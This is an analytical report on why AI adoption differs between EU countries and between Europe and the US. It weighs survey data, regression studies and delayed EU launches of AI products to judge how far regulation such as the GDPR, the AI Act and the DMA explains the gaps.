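For the AI Act, a more convincing study could compare uses of AI instead of whole countries. Using AI to screen job applicants will carry high-risk duties from December 2027, but using it to draft job advertisements will not. Researchers could measure how the gap in adoption between these two uses changes in the EU and elsewhere, much as Jin and colleagues did with data-heavy industries. They would need data on each use from well before the duties begin, which surveys that ask only whether a firm uses AI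 cannot provide.

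## What European firms say holds them back, and whether it does

The GDPR and the AI Act apply in every EU member state, yet the share of firms using AI is about eight times as high in Denmark as in Romania. Common rules alone cannot explain this difference, but they could still be reducing adoption in every country. Many firms that considered AI but don't use it cite unclear law as one reason.

### The same laws, very different adoption rates

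The table shows the share of firms with at least ten employees that used AI. The 2021 and 2025 rates are Eurostat figures, taken from its *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) and *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), and from Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The 2026 rates come from the national statistical offices of the two leading countries.

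| | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 24% | 42.0% | 59% |
| Finland | 16% | 37.8% | 55% |
| EU | 8% | 20% | |
| Bulgaria | 3% | 8.5% | |
| Poland | 3% | 8.4% | |
| Romania | 1% | 5.2% | |

Small differences in such figures mean little. According to B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026), the Danish rate was 15% in 2023, which would mean, implausibly, that AI use fell by more than a third after 2021. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too wide and too steady to be a result of survey error.

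This gap predates the AI Act. Denmark already led and Romania already came last in early 2021, more than three years before the Act became law. Mostly the same countries also lead and lag in older technology. The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind* (2026) reports that 73% of firms in Denmark and Finland used business software, such as programs for managing customer contacts, in 2025, compared with 32% in Romania and 31% in Bulgaria. Firms with few digital records and few people who can work with them will probably be slow to use AI under any law.

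Differences in firm size don't explain the gap either. In 2025, 26% of Bulgarian firms with 250 or more employees used AI, against 55% of firms that size across the EU. Bulgaria therefore doesn't lag only because it has many small firms that cannot afford to comply.

The spread between countries is nevertheless little help in estimating how much the common rules reduce adoption. If EU law reduces adoption in every country by a fifth, then without it Denmark's rate in 2025 would have been 52.5% and Romania's 6.5%. The Danish rate would still be about eight times the Romanian one, so we cannot tell from the ratio whether the law has any effect.

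Some of the gap could also come from the way countries apply EU law. National authorities enforce the common rules, as Italy's suspension of ChatGPT showed, and a firm with an experienced legal department will find the same duty easier to meet than one without.

The table shows that the rules in force so far are compatible with high and fast-growing adoption. Adoption rose by 17 percentage points in both Denmark and Finland in the year to 2026, when parts of the AI Act already applied, though not its high-risk duties. It might have grown faster without those rules, but something else must explain Romania's low rate.

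### The reasons firms give

Eurostat asks firms that have considered using AI but don't use it why they decided against it, and firms can give several reasons. The most detailed account of their answers is *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026) adds the figure for cost.

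| Reason for not using AI, EU, 2025 | Non-users that had considered AI | All firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.3% | 7.8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | about 6.0% |
| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 52.7% | about 5.9% |
| Costs too high | 38.4% | about 4.3% |
| AI not useful for the firm | 17.8% | about 2.0% |

The two columns differ so much because only 11.1% of EU firms answer the question. Apart from the first row, the last column follows from that share. Another 20% already use AI. The remaining 69% neither use it nor have considered it, and Eurostat doesn't ask them why.

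The share of medium-sized firms that call AI not useful, about 2%, does not include firms that have never thought about AI, even those that would find it useless. It is therefore weak support for Markeviciute's (2026) inference, in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, that most firms see AI's value.

A comparison between countries can reverse depending on whether the percentages are of firms that had considered AI or of all firms. Among Bulgarian firms that had considered AI, 72.7% reported a lack of expertise, slightly more than the EU average. Among all Bulgarian firms, the figure is 3.6%, less than half the EU average, because so few had considered AI. Denmark and Finland are among the countries where the largest share of all medium-sized firms report a lack of expertise (15.4% and 14.0%). Markeviciute takes this as a sign of self-criticism in countries that lead in adoption.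 A simpler explanation is that more firms there have looked into AI and found that they lack the expertise.

The figures also give a rough idea of how many more firms might use AI if the law were clear. If every firm that cited unclear legal consequences had adopted AI, the EU rate in 2025 would have been 26% instead of 20%. In Bulgaria it would have been 11% instead of 8.5%, still far below Denmark's 42%. The real gain would be smaller, since the average firm gave more than two reasons, and clearer law alone would not lead a firm to adopt AI if it also lacked staff who understand it.

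However, this estimate leaves out two groups. Some firms may never have considered AI because they had heard that the rules were strict. Others use AI for office work but avoid it for hiring or credit decisions, where the law is stricter. If either group is large, the effect of legal uncertainty on AI use is larger than estimated.

The answers also don't show which laws the firms find unclear. A firm may be worried about the AI Act, about who is liable if a chatbot gives a customer wrong advice, or about who owns the text a chatbot writes. The AI Act became law between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, but the share of firms citing legal uncertainty rose only from 52.5% to 53.6%. Concerns about data protection and privacy rose more, from 48.8% to 52.7%. Two surveys are too few to establish a trend, and the firms that considered AI in 2025 were not the same ones as in 2024.

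### Obstacles for firms that already use AI

The European Central Bank (ECB) asked a wider group similar questions in December 2025, in a regular survey of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues found in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* that around 70% of firms used AI. Of all firms, 33% were experimenting with it, running pilot projects or using it very infrequently, 31% used it moderately and only 7% used it significantly.

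The 70% is much higher than Eurostat's rate, partly because the ECB survey includes experiments and gives more weight to firms with many employees. For Italy, the ECB survey gives 52%, while TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) cites a Eurostat figure of 16.4%.

Country rankings also change when only heavier use is counted. Finland comes second for any use, at 82%, but only around 35% of its firms use AI moderately or significantly, below the euro area average of 38%. The Netherlands leads on both any use (85%) and significant use (23%). Large firms are far more likely than very small ones to use AI at all, yet the share of significant users is 7% to 8% at every size. Fixed compliance costs should hold small firms back most from significant use, so this is mild evidence that such costs have not been the main obstacle so far.

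The ECB asked all firms except the significant users for their two main reasons for not using AI, or for not using it more. About 63% of the firms it asked were already using AI to some extent. The answers were:

- lack of AI skills: 25%
- concerns about data, privacy or ethics: 19%
- incompatibility with existing systems: 19%
- AI not useful for the firm: 16%
- distrust of AI's results: 13%
- costs higher than the expected benefits: 9%

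These figures are probably shares of all answers, not shares of firms as Ferrando and colleagues describe them, because they add up to about 100% even though each firm could give two reasons. If so, up to half of the firms may have named a lack of skills.

Legal uncertainty was not an answer option. A firm worried about the AI Act had to choose something else, perhaps the item on data, privacy and ethics, which mixes legal duties with moral doubts and fear of bad publicity. The survey confirms that a lack of skills is a common problem, but it cannot show how important regulation is by comparison.

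Firms that know AI well often report more concerns. In information technology and research, where 91% of firms use AI and 28% use it significantly, concerns about data, privacy and ethics account for 26% of the answers, the highest share of any sector. Large firms use AI more than small and medium-sized ones, and they also mention these concerns more (23% versus 16%). In Italy and Ireland, where the fewest firms use AI, the share is only 16%. Evidently, firms can have serious concerns about privacy and still use AI.

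Firms may also underrate obstacles they do name. Few said AI costs more than it is worth. Yet Ferrando and colleagues found that firms with internal funds to draw on were 8.7 percentage points more likely to use AI than others of the same size, industry and country. For firms with subsidised bank loans, the difference was 7.2 points. The reason may be that successful firms both have more money and use more AI, but some firms may also believe AI would pay off and be unable to afford the initial expense.

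Other obstacles don't appear in the answers because firms are unaware of them. Around 80% of firms underestimated how many similar firms had invested in AI, by 18 percentage points on average. The field experiment by Baumann and colleagues suggests that this underestimate leads them to plan less AI investment themselves.

### Testing the reasons against actual adoption

If an obstacle holds firms back, adoption should be lower where more firms report it. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with Eurostat data on 24 industries in 15 EU countries for 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Their main measure is extensive adoption, the share of firms that use at least three AI technologies. The average share across industries and countries rose from about 3% to 15% over the period.

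A simple comparison of Denmark with Greece would prove little, because the two countries differ in so many ways. The researchers therefore use a regression that allows for the general level of AI use in each country, industry and year. Suppose that 10% of firms across the whole sample use AI extensively. In one country the rate is 5 points higher than average, and in construction it is 6 points lower. One would then expect 10 + 5 − 6 = 9% in that country's construction industry. If the true figure is 7%, the regression asks whether obstacles are also more common there than one would expect from the country and the industry. (These figures are invented.)

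The regression also controls for staff training, management, regulation, the age of the workforce and public support for research. Because firms that report one obstacle often report others, Cette and colleagues combine related answers into scores. One score covers legal uncertainty, ethics and privacy. Another covers missing expertise, missing data, incompatible systems and the view that AI is not useful. They treat cost separately.

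The table shows how many standard deviations higher or lower extensive adoption is where an obstacle is one standard deviation more common. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Obstacle | Average of 2021–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, ethical and privacy concerns | −0.16* | +0.07 |
| Missing skills, data, compatible systems or usefulness | +0.03 | −0.27* |
| Cost | −0.11* | +0.02 |

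Up to 2024, extensive adoption was lower in industries with more legal, ethical and privacy concerns, and in those where more firms found AI too expensive. In 2025 neither factor was associated with lower adoption, but a lack of skills, data and compatible systems was. Cette and colleagues explain this as a normal progression in which firms first worry about whether they may use a new technology and what it will cost, then, once many have started using it, about whether they have the people and systems to make it work.

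This fits the ECB survey, in which firms in the countries with the most AI users complained more about incompatible systems than firms elsewhere. The shift also looks too large to be chance, since the changes in the first two rows are both more than twice their standard error, assuming the two periods are independent.

Part of the shift may, however, come from a change in what counts as extensive adoption. In 2025 Eurostat added generative AI to its list of technologies, so a firm with a single chatbot might now tick text analysis, text generation and generative AI, and count as an extensive adopter. Cette and colleagues compared their broader index of AI use with and without the new item and found little difference for 2025. They could not do the same for the share of firms with at least three technologies, which is the measure in the table.

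Legal worries could still have had a modest negative effect on adoption in 2025, since the margin of error runs from about −0.10 to +0.25. The obstacles also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Cette and colleagues put them into the regression one at a time, each, including legal uncertainty, was associated with lower adoption.

It is also unclear whether perceived obstacles affect adoption or result from it. All the obstacles became more common between 2021 and 2025, while adoption rose roughly fivefold, and firms probably discover many of them by trying to use AI. To reduce the influence of that experience, the researchers replaced each industry's own answers with the average for other countries and got similar results. This helps if the influence is limited to one country. But AI spread through the same industries across Europe at about the same time,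 so answers from abroad may also reflect experience with it.

The factors most consistently associated with higher adoption were staff with IT training and investment in management. AI use was also higher where more of the workforce was aged 25 to 49, although this link was weaker in industries whose work AI can do or speed up. Firms' complaints about missing skills therefore have some basis, since other measures of skills, most of them taken before the period began, were also linked to adoption.

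### Job protection and rules on suppliers

Older laws that don't mention AI may also matter. Cette and colleagues used indicators from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to look for a link between adoption and several kinds of regulation.

One of them measures how strict a country's rules on hiring and dismissal are. In theory, strict rules could either hinder or help AI adoption. A firm that wants to reorganise its work around AI may have to move or dismiss people, and strict rules make that slow and expensive. But a firm that cannot easily replace its workers has more reason to train them, which would help it use AI.

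Strict rules should matter most in industries with high worker turnover. Cette and colleagues therefore ask whether these industries lag further behind low-turnover ones in strict countries than in lenient ones. They use US turnover rates because a European country's own turnover depends partly on its laws.

Another indicator covers rules that limit competition in energy, transport, communications, retail and professional services such as law and accounting. Such rules can raise the price of electricity, network connections or advice, so the indicator counts more in industries that buy more from these sectors. A third indicator covers the regulation of digital markets, such as merger control and rules on access to data, and counts more in industries with more digital work.

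The results for 2021 to 2025 are again in standard deviations, and asterisks have the same meaning as before.

| Rules | Share of firms using no AI | Index of AI use | Share using at least three technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hiring and dismissal rules, in high-turnover industries | +0.22 | −0.49* | −0.54* |
| Anticompetitive rules in supplier industries | +0.02 | −0.10* | −0.08 |
| Digital market regulation, in digital industries | +1.25* | −0.74 | −0.79 |

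The sizes in different rows are hard to compare because the regression removes differences between countries and between industries, which account for most of the variation in the measures of job protection and digital regulation.

Firms use AI less extensively where dismissal rules are strict, but the rules have no clear link with the share of firms that use no AI. That makes sense if a firm can try a chatbot without changing anyone's job and runs into labour law only when it wants to reorganise a department. The result also held when other measures of an industry's exposure to these rules replaced turnover.

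The comparison still has a weakness. When Cette and colleagues split their sample by turnover for another purpose, the split roughly separated services from manufacturing. Anything else that holds back AI in the service industries of countries with strict labour law, such as having many small family firms, could therefore look like an effect of the law.

The evidence on suppliers is weaker. The link with extensive adoption is significant only at the 10% level, and in the 2025 data alone none of the links is significant. The result for digital market regulation is large and negative, but Cette and colleagues call it tentative. Countries differed little on this indicator in 2018, so a few unusual cases may drive the result.

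All the regulation measures in the main results date from 2018 or earlier, so AI adoption cannot have influenced the rules, but the study misses later reforms. The sample leaves out Romania, Poland and Bulgaria, the countries with the lowest adoption, as well as France, which did not ask its firms about obstacles.

Cette and colleagues recommend making strict dismissal rules more flexible in high-turnover industries, which would have downsides for workers that they do not weigh. They also suggest that a clear and stable legal framework, such as the AI Act could provide, might make firms less hesitant. Their regression cannot test this, because a law that applies equally in all 15 countries changes adoption in all of them at once, and the method treats that change as part of the general level of AI use in each country and year. It cannot test the effect of the GDPR for the same reason.

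## Why AI use is higher in the United States than in Europe

Most American firms are subject to neither the AI Act nor the GDPR, so the United States provides a comparison that studies within the EU lack. American workers use AI more than European workers do, and critics of European regulation often cite this as proof that strict rules slow adoption.

### The size of the gap

Bick and colleagues put the same questions to workers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands in mid-2025 and again in January and February 2026. They recruited people from an online panel, about 5,000 per country for the first round and 3,000 for the second, and weighted the answers to match each country's workforce. In early 2026, 43% of US workers used generative AI for their job, compared with an average of 32% in the six European countries, where rates ranged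 from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK.

Americans also spend more of their working time using AI. They use it for 5.2% of all working hours, roughly double the share in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands, and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. Between the two rounds, the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the US but by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in those last three countries, which widened the gap.

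In early 2025, 7% of US firms used AI to produce goods or services, compared with an EU average of 4%, but the share was higher in Sweden (9%) and Austria than in the US.

Price is unlikely to explain the gap. Tools like ChatGPT cost about the same in the United States and Europe, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026), a summary by the same researchers.

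### Splitting the gap into parts

Part of the gap may exist because more Americans do the kind of work for which AI is useful. Economists can estimate the size of that part with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Here is an invented example with two countries and two kinds of worker:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in office jobs | 60% | 40% |
| AI use among office workers | 60% | 50% |
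| AI use among other workers | 20% | 15% |
| AI use among all workers | 44% | 29% |

The gap is 15 points. If B kept its own mix of jobs but each kind of worker used AI as much as in A, B's rate would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36%. The 8 points between 36% and A's 44% come from the different mix of jobs, or composition. The other 7 points come from lower use in B among workers of the same kind, and remain unexplained.

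Bick and colleagues estimated how much of the gap in AI use comes from differences in workers' age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size. AI use varies with these characteristics in similar ways in all seven countries. On average, the rate is 25 percentage points higher among workers with a university degree than among those without one, and 14 points higher among workers up to age 45 than among older workers. Differences in workforce composition account for 6.1 points of the average 10.9-point gap, or 55%. Two thirds of that contribution comes from occupation, industry and firm size.

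The result differs a lot between countries. The mix of workers and firms accounts for Sweden's entire gap, but with an American mix the British rate would be even lower. The average may also be smaller than 55%. In the Brookings podcast *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026), recorded two months after the conference draft, co-author Adam Blandin put it at "between a third and a half".

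Regulation could partly explain the part of the gap that comes from composition. For example, the labour rules that apply to French firms once they have 50 employees may leave France with fewer of the large firms that use AI most. That would be an effect of labour law, not of rules on AI.

Workplace size also offers a rough test of the argument about compliance costs. If fixed costs were the main obstacle in Europe, the gap should be widest in small firms. Bick and colleagues found that US use was systematically higher only in workplaces with more than 10 employees. This is evidence against a large effect of compliance costs on everyday chatbot use, though very small firms may ignore the rules. It doesn't show whether these costs affect the use of AI for hiring or credit scoring, which the survey didn't ask about separately.

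### Employers who encourage AI use

Earlier research found that American firms gained more from computers than European firms did, largely because of how they were managed. Bick and colleagues therefore asked workers whether their employer rewards good performance, promotes people for it and acts when someone consistently performs poorly. AI use was 9.6 percentage points higher where the combined score was one standard deviation higher. The researchers also cite an official survey of British firms from late 2023, in which 2% of firms in the bottom tenth for management used AI, compared with 20% in the top tenth.

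Well-managed firms seem to have more AI users because they promote AI actively. Bick and colleagues estimated how use varies with the support that workers get, allowing for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and countries:

| Support from the employer | Workers using AI |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| AI tools only | 21% |
| Encouragement only | 47% |

Neither training nor the management score made a difference once the researchers took encouragement and tools into account. In the US, 42% of employees get both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy.

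When Bick and colleagues added employer encouragement to the decomposition, encouragement and composition together accounted for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries, and for 67% in the UK. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap. Composition's share fell well below the original 55%, presumably because employers also encourage AI use in the jobs and firms that use it most.

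These are correlations, as Bick and colleagues stress. A manager may start encouraging AI after noticing that staff already use it, and workers who use AI may be more likely to remember being encouraged.

Still, the figures suggest that employers' decisions matter even for a tool that anyone can open in a browser. Demirer, who discussed the study at the Brookings conference in March 2026, compares AI with early personal computers, which employees smuggled into offices and claimed on expenses as "paperweights and office supplies". But 44% of US employees get no encouragement, tools or training, and if only 10% of them use AI, they account for about 4 points of the US rate of 43%. Most users have some support from their employer, so a law that makes employers cautious could reduce use considerably.

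### Legal risk and encouragement

Regulation may still play a part even though employers' encouragement accounts for nearly the whole gap, because legal risk may be one reason European employers encourage AI less. An employer who tells staff to use a chatbot may be held responsible for the customer data they type into it and for any of its mistakes that end up in their work.

Suppose that in two countries 70% of encouraged workers use AI and 20% of the others do. Employers encourage half of all workers in the first country and 30% in the second. The rates of use are then 45% and 35%, and the decomposition attributes the whole gap of 10 points to encouragement. Now suppose that, without fear of liability, employers in the second country would encourage 40% of workers. Its rate would be 40%, so the law causes half of the gap. The decomposition gives the same result as it would if the law had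 no effect at all. (These figures are invented.)

The other discussant, Raffaella Sadun (2026) of Harvard Business School, raises this problem in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*. She asks whether European employers encourage AI less because they are responding sensibly to labour laws, regulation and workers' skills, or because of problems inside firms. Such problems include not knowing what AI can do, experimenting too little, and resistance from experts whose knowledge AI makes less valuable. If the problems lie inside firms, subsidised AI licences, shared testing facilities and networks between firms might help more than changing the law.

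The management score may also partly reflect labour law. One of its three questions is whether the employer acts against poor performance, which is harder where dismissal rules are strict. This would fit the finding that, where such rules are strict, European firms in high-turnover industries use AI less extensively.

However, management also seems to matter independently of the law. Bick and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, which found that American multinationals' workplaces in Europe, which operated under European law, were also better managed, and that management accounted for most of the American advantage in returns from information technology. The study predates AI tools, and multinationals are not typical firms, but a similar comparison of American-owned and locally owned workplaces in Europe would be a better test for AI than comparing whole countries.

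The UK has no general AI law, yet its workers use AI less than Americans do, even though its mix of jobs and firms favours AI use. British firms that sell to the EU may have to follow the AI Act, but that can hardly explain a gap across the whole workforce. Privacy law could still contribute to the gap, because the UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU.

In the podcast, Blandin advises minimising both uncertainty about AI policy and the obstacles firms face when they reorganise. This advice is consistent with the models of waiting and the evidence on dismissal rules, but Bick and colleagues' study did not measure policy uncertainty or obstacles to reorganisation.

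### Lags that are older than AI law

Europe was also slower to adopt other technologies. Demirer notes that American shops adopted scanners and barcodes four to six years before European shops did. Video streaming started in the US in 2007 and reached Europe five years later. American companies were running commercial driverless taxis by 2020, while Germany authorised them only in 2025.

The AI Act and the GDPR cannot explain why Europe adopted barcodes later than the United States, because neither law existed then. If Europe usually adopts new technologies several years later, it would probably have lagged in AI without either law, and the laws cannot have caused the whole gap.

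But older rules may have contributed to Europe's earlier lags. For driverless taxis, the delay Demirer cites is a delay in authorisation. The lags in barcodes and streaming have other plausible explanations, such as smaller shops and a market divided by language. The history therefore weakens the case against AI law more than the case against regulation in general. Strict rules on dismissing workers, for example, could have slowed the reorganisation that computers required and could now be doing the same with AI.

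The gap in personal use is harder to explain by rules on employers, because people don't need their employer's approval to use AI in their own time. Demirer points out that 61% of American workers use generative AI outside their job, compared with 43% to 55% in the European countries. Europeans are also more likely to say they don't use generative AI at work mainly because they haven't heard of it (about 15% to 23%, against 12% in the US). People who don't use AI at home may be slower to try it at work, so some of the gap at work probably begins outside the workplace.

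The gap is wider at work, however. In relative terms, the US rate is 11% to 41% higher than the European rates for personal use and 18% to 68% higher for use at work. Something about workplaces seems to add to the difference, possibly legal risk or management. Rules on suppliers could affect both kinds of use if they delay products.

Demirer doubts that attitudes explain the gap, because surveys find little trust in AI on either side of the Atlantic. Demirer does list regulatory cost as a possible cause, citing the GDPR research and AI features that arrived late in Europe, along with information, market size, competition and the cost of reorganising a firm. Nobody has yet measured how much each of these possible causes contributes.

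### Executives in four countries

Australia is a useful check because, like the United States, it has no general AI law. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in Australia, the United States, the UK and Germany the same questions.

| | Firms using AI | Executives' own use per week | Productivity gain expected from AI over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 1.7 hours | 2.3% |
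| United Kingdom | 71% | 1.4 hours | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 1.4 hours | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 1.5 hours | 0.9% |

Germany is the only one of the four countries under the AI Act, but reported use was lowest in Australia, which has no general AI law. The absence of such a law is therefore not enough to produce high adoption. Germany's rate might still have been higher without the Act, and the four countries differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one law.

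The order of the bottom two is also less certain than it looks. The Australian figure comes from 602 firms, so its margin of error is about 4 points either way. Macquarie University has run the Australian panel only since 2024, whereas central banks have run the other three for longer. The German rate of 65% is two and a half times Eurostat's 26% for early 2025, and the ranking could change if some panels overrepresent large firms more than others do.

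Executives use AI for about the same amount of time in all four countries, so German managers are probably not much more wary of it than American ones. They differ more in what they expect from it. A firm that expects a gain of 0.9% has less reason to buy AI tools and urge its staff to use them than one that expects 2.3%. Yotzov and colleagues suggest that German and Australian firms may expect AI to affect employment less because their labour markets are more regulated. Those two countries also report the lowest use, so labour law is again at least as likely an explanation as AI law.

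### What the gap is worth

Bick and colleagues asked people who had used AI in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, the time saved was 2.3% of working hours in the US and 1.4% in the six European countries, where it ranged from 1.0% in France to 1.8% in the UK. The difference of 0.9 percentage points is about 20 minutes in a 40-hour week. Most of this difference is because more Americans use AI, not because each user saves more time.

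A second method gives a much larger figure. US industries with 10 points more AI use had about 2.9 points more productivity growth, relative to their earlier trends, between late 2022 and late 2025. Applied to the 11-point gap in AI use between the US and Europe, this would mean a US productivity advantage of 3.2 points. Bick and colleagues warn that the link may not be causal. Industries that were already speeding up for other reasons may also have adopted AI faster.

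The executives estimated that AI had raised productivity over the previous three years by only 0.24% to 0.29% in the US, the UK and Germany, and by 0.49% in Australia. These estimates may be small because workers save time without producing more, or because executives don't notice small gains.

If European rules had caused the entire gap in AI use at work, the loss so far would be about 0.9% of working time by the workers' estimates and close to zero by the executives'. The loss could grow, since American executives expect AI to raise productivity over the next three years by more than twice as much as German executives do.

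## AI products launched late or withheld because of rules

Rules may also widen the gap by keeping products out of Europe. Launch dates are public, so late launches are easier to document than purchases that firms decided against. The causes of the delays are harder to establish, because a company that wants a law changed has a reason to blame that law.

### Late launches since 2024

Companies and commentators mostly blame late or withheld AI launches on three EU laws: the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest platforms. The DMA requires Apple to let rival products work with the iPhone's operating system as well as Apple's own products do.

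Major tech products typically reach the EU three to five months after the United States, according to *Consumer waiting game* (Markeviciute, 2025). The delay has varied more for well-known AI products.

| Product | EU launch | Delay after the US | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | March 2025 | 18 months | GDPR |
| Google's AI Overviews in search | March 2025, in eight countries | About 9 months | Unclear |
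| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | March 2025 | 5 months | DMA |
| Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent | March 2025 | 7 weeks | Unclear |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Still withheld in early November 2026 | Open | DMA |
| Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, for Pro subscribers | 2 December 2026 | 9 weeks | Unclear |
| Muse, Meta's personal agent | 7 December 2026 | 13 weeks | Unclear |

TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* covers the first three cases and also reports that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe.

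Meta AI is the clearest case of a product that changed before launch. In May 2024, Meta told Europeans that it would train its AI on their public posts unless they filled in an objection form. Meta paused the plan after Ireland's data protection regulator said it violated the GDPR, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Meta called the decision "a step backwards for European innovation". Meta AI reached the EU in 2025. It offered only text chat at first, and Meta had not trained it on EU users' data.

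### Siri AI and the Digital Markets Act

In June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, but withheld it from iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple wrote in its press release *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that regulators had accepted none of its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. The European Commission rejected the blame, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). In August the Commission published answers to common questions that gave a rather different account from Apple's, according to Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026).

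Apple planned to offer Siri AI to EU users on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads. This suggests the DMA is the relevant law, because its duties for operating systems cover only Apple's iPhones and iPads, while the GDPR and the AI Act apply to Macs too. But the comparison cannot show whether the DMA left Apple no acceptable way to launch or Apple held the product back to put pressure on the EU, because Apple would withhold it on the same devices in either case.

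The Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman favours the second explanation, according to van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*. In October, Gurman thought a delay of about five months was the best case. In *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), mobiFlip calls Apple's reason a pretext and argues that Apple could have launched without certain extras. It suspects that the product was unfinished and lacked too many languages. But an unfinished product would not explain why Apple treated Macs and iPhones differently. Users in China, where the DMA doesn't apply, must also wait, according to Chen (2026), in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*.

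### The personal agents

OpenAI launched Dots, agents that carry out tasks on their own, on 29 September 2026. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the UK could not use them, but Business Premium customers everywhere could, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026). OpenAI ended the restriction on 2 December, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

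Neither the DMA nor the AI Act is in force in Switzerland or the UK, but both countries have privacy laws similar to the GDPR, so privacy law fits the pattern best. It could also explain the exception for businesses, because a business customer takes on much of the legal responsibility for the data it enters. Language is an unlikely cause, since business users in the same countries had access.

Limited computing power is another possibility. OpenAI cited better efficiency when it opened Dots to cheaper subscriptions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Limited computing power could explain why OpenAI started with few users, but not why it left out these particular countries.

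Meta launched Muse in the US on 8 September and in the UK two weeks before the EU, according to Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (2026). The DMA's duties apply to core platform services, and Muse does not currently count as one, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). The DMA is therefore a less likely cause of the later EU launch, although people can also use Muse through WhatsApp.

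EU users decide separately which of their accounts Muse may read and whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026). These controls would help Meta comply with the GDPR, but that doesn't prove Meta added them for Europe. Meta also launched Muse in the EU before fully adapting it to local markets, since Faisal reports that local shopping and travel partners will follow later.

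### A count of 375 releases

Individual cases cannot show how common delays are. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the most systematic count, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, in June 2026. The count covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers looked for models that reached the EU or the UK later than the US, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each case.

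| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Late or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Late or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |

These shares correspond to 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as limited computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready.

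Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies wanted to train on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. However, the law firm Taylor Wessing's 2024 review of product delays links the AI Act to a delay by OpenAI, the DMA to delays by Apple, and the GDPR to delays by Meta.

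The GovAI data are little help in predicting the AI Act's effect, because the Act's duties for model developers applied only during the last ten months of the period they cover and could not yet be enforced. Dots and Muse launched after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so the Act could have contributed to their delays in the EU.

The EU had more delays than the UK, although their privacy laws are similar. The researchers think this is because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively, as when Italy suspended ChatGPT, and were slower to explain how it applies to language models. If so, governments could reduce delays by giving earlier guidance, without weakening the law.

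Delays have also become rarer. No publicly released model came late to the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. Companies may have become better at compliance, and regulators have answered some open questions. The researchers suggest that US national security policy may now be the greater barrier to European access, citing US export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos.

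This count is an imperfect measure of what Europeans missed. It covers models rather than products, so it leaves out Apple entirely and misses late features that run on a model already on sale. It also gives a little-used model the same weight as a popular one. The EU lacked the highest-ranked model only once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European developers could build on the model from the first day. The public sources for the causes include companies' own explanations, which may be self-serving.

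Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, writes that the count of delayed releases shows data protection rules "stalling AI adoption", but the researchers did not measure adoption. Demirer's slides state that regulation delayed most AI product features in Europe. That could be true even if only 11% of models came late, but the slides give no count of delayed features.

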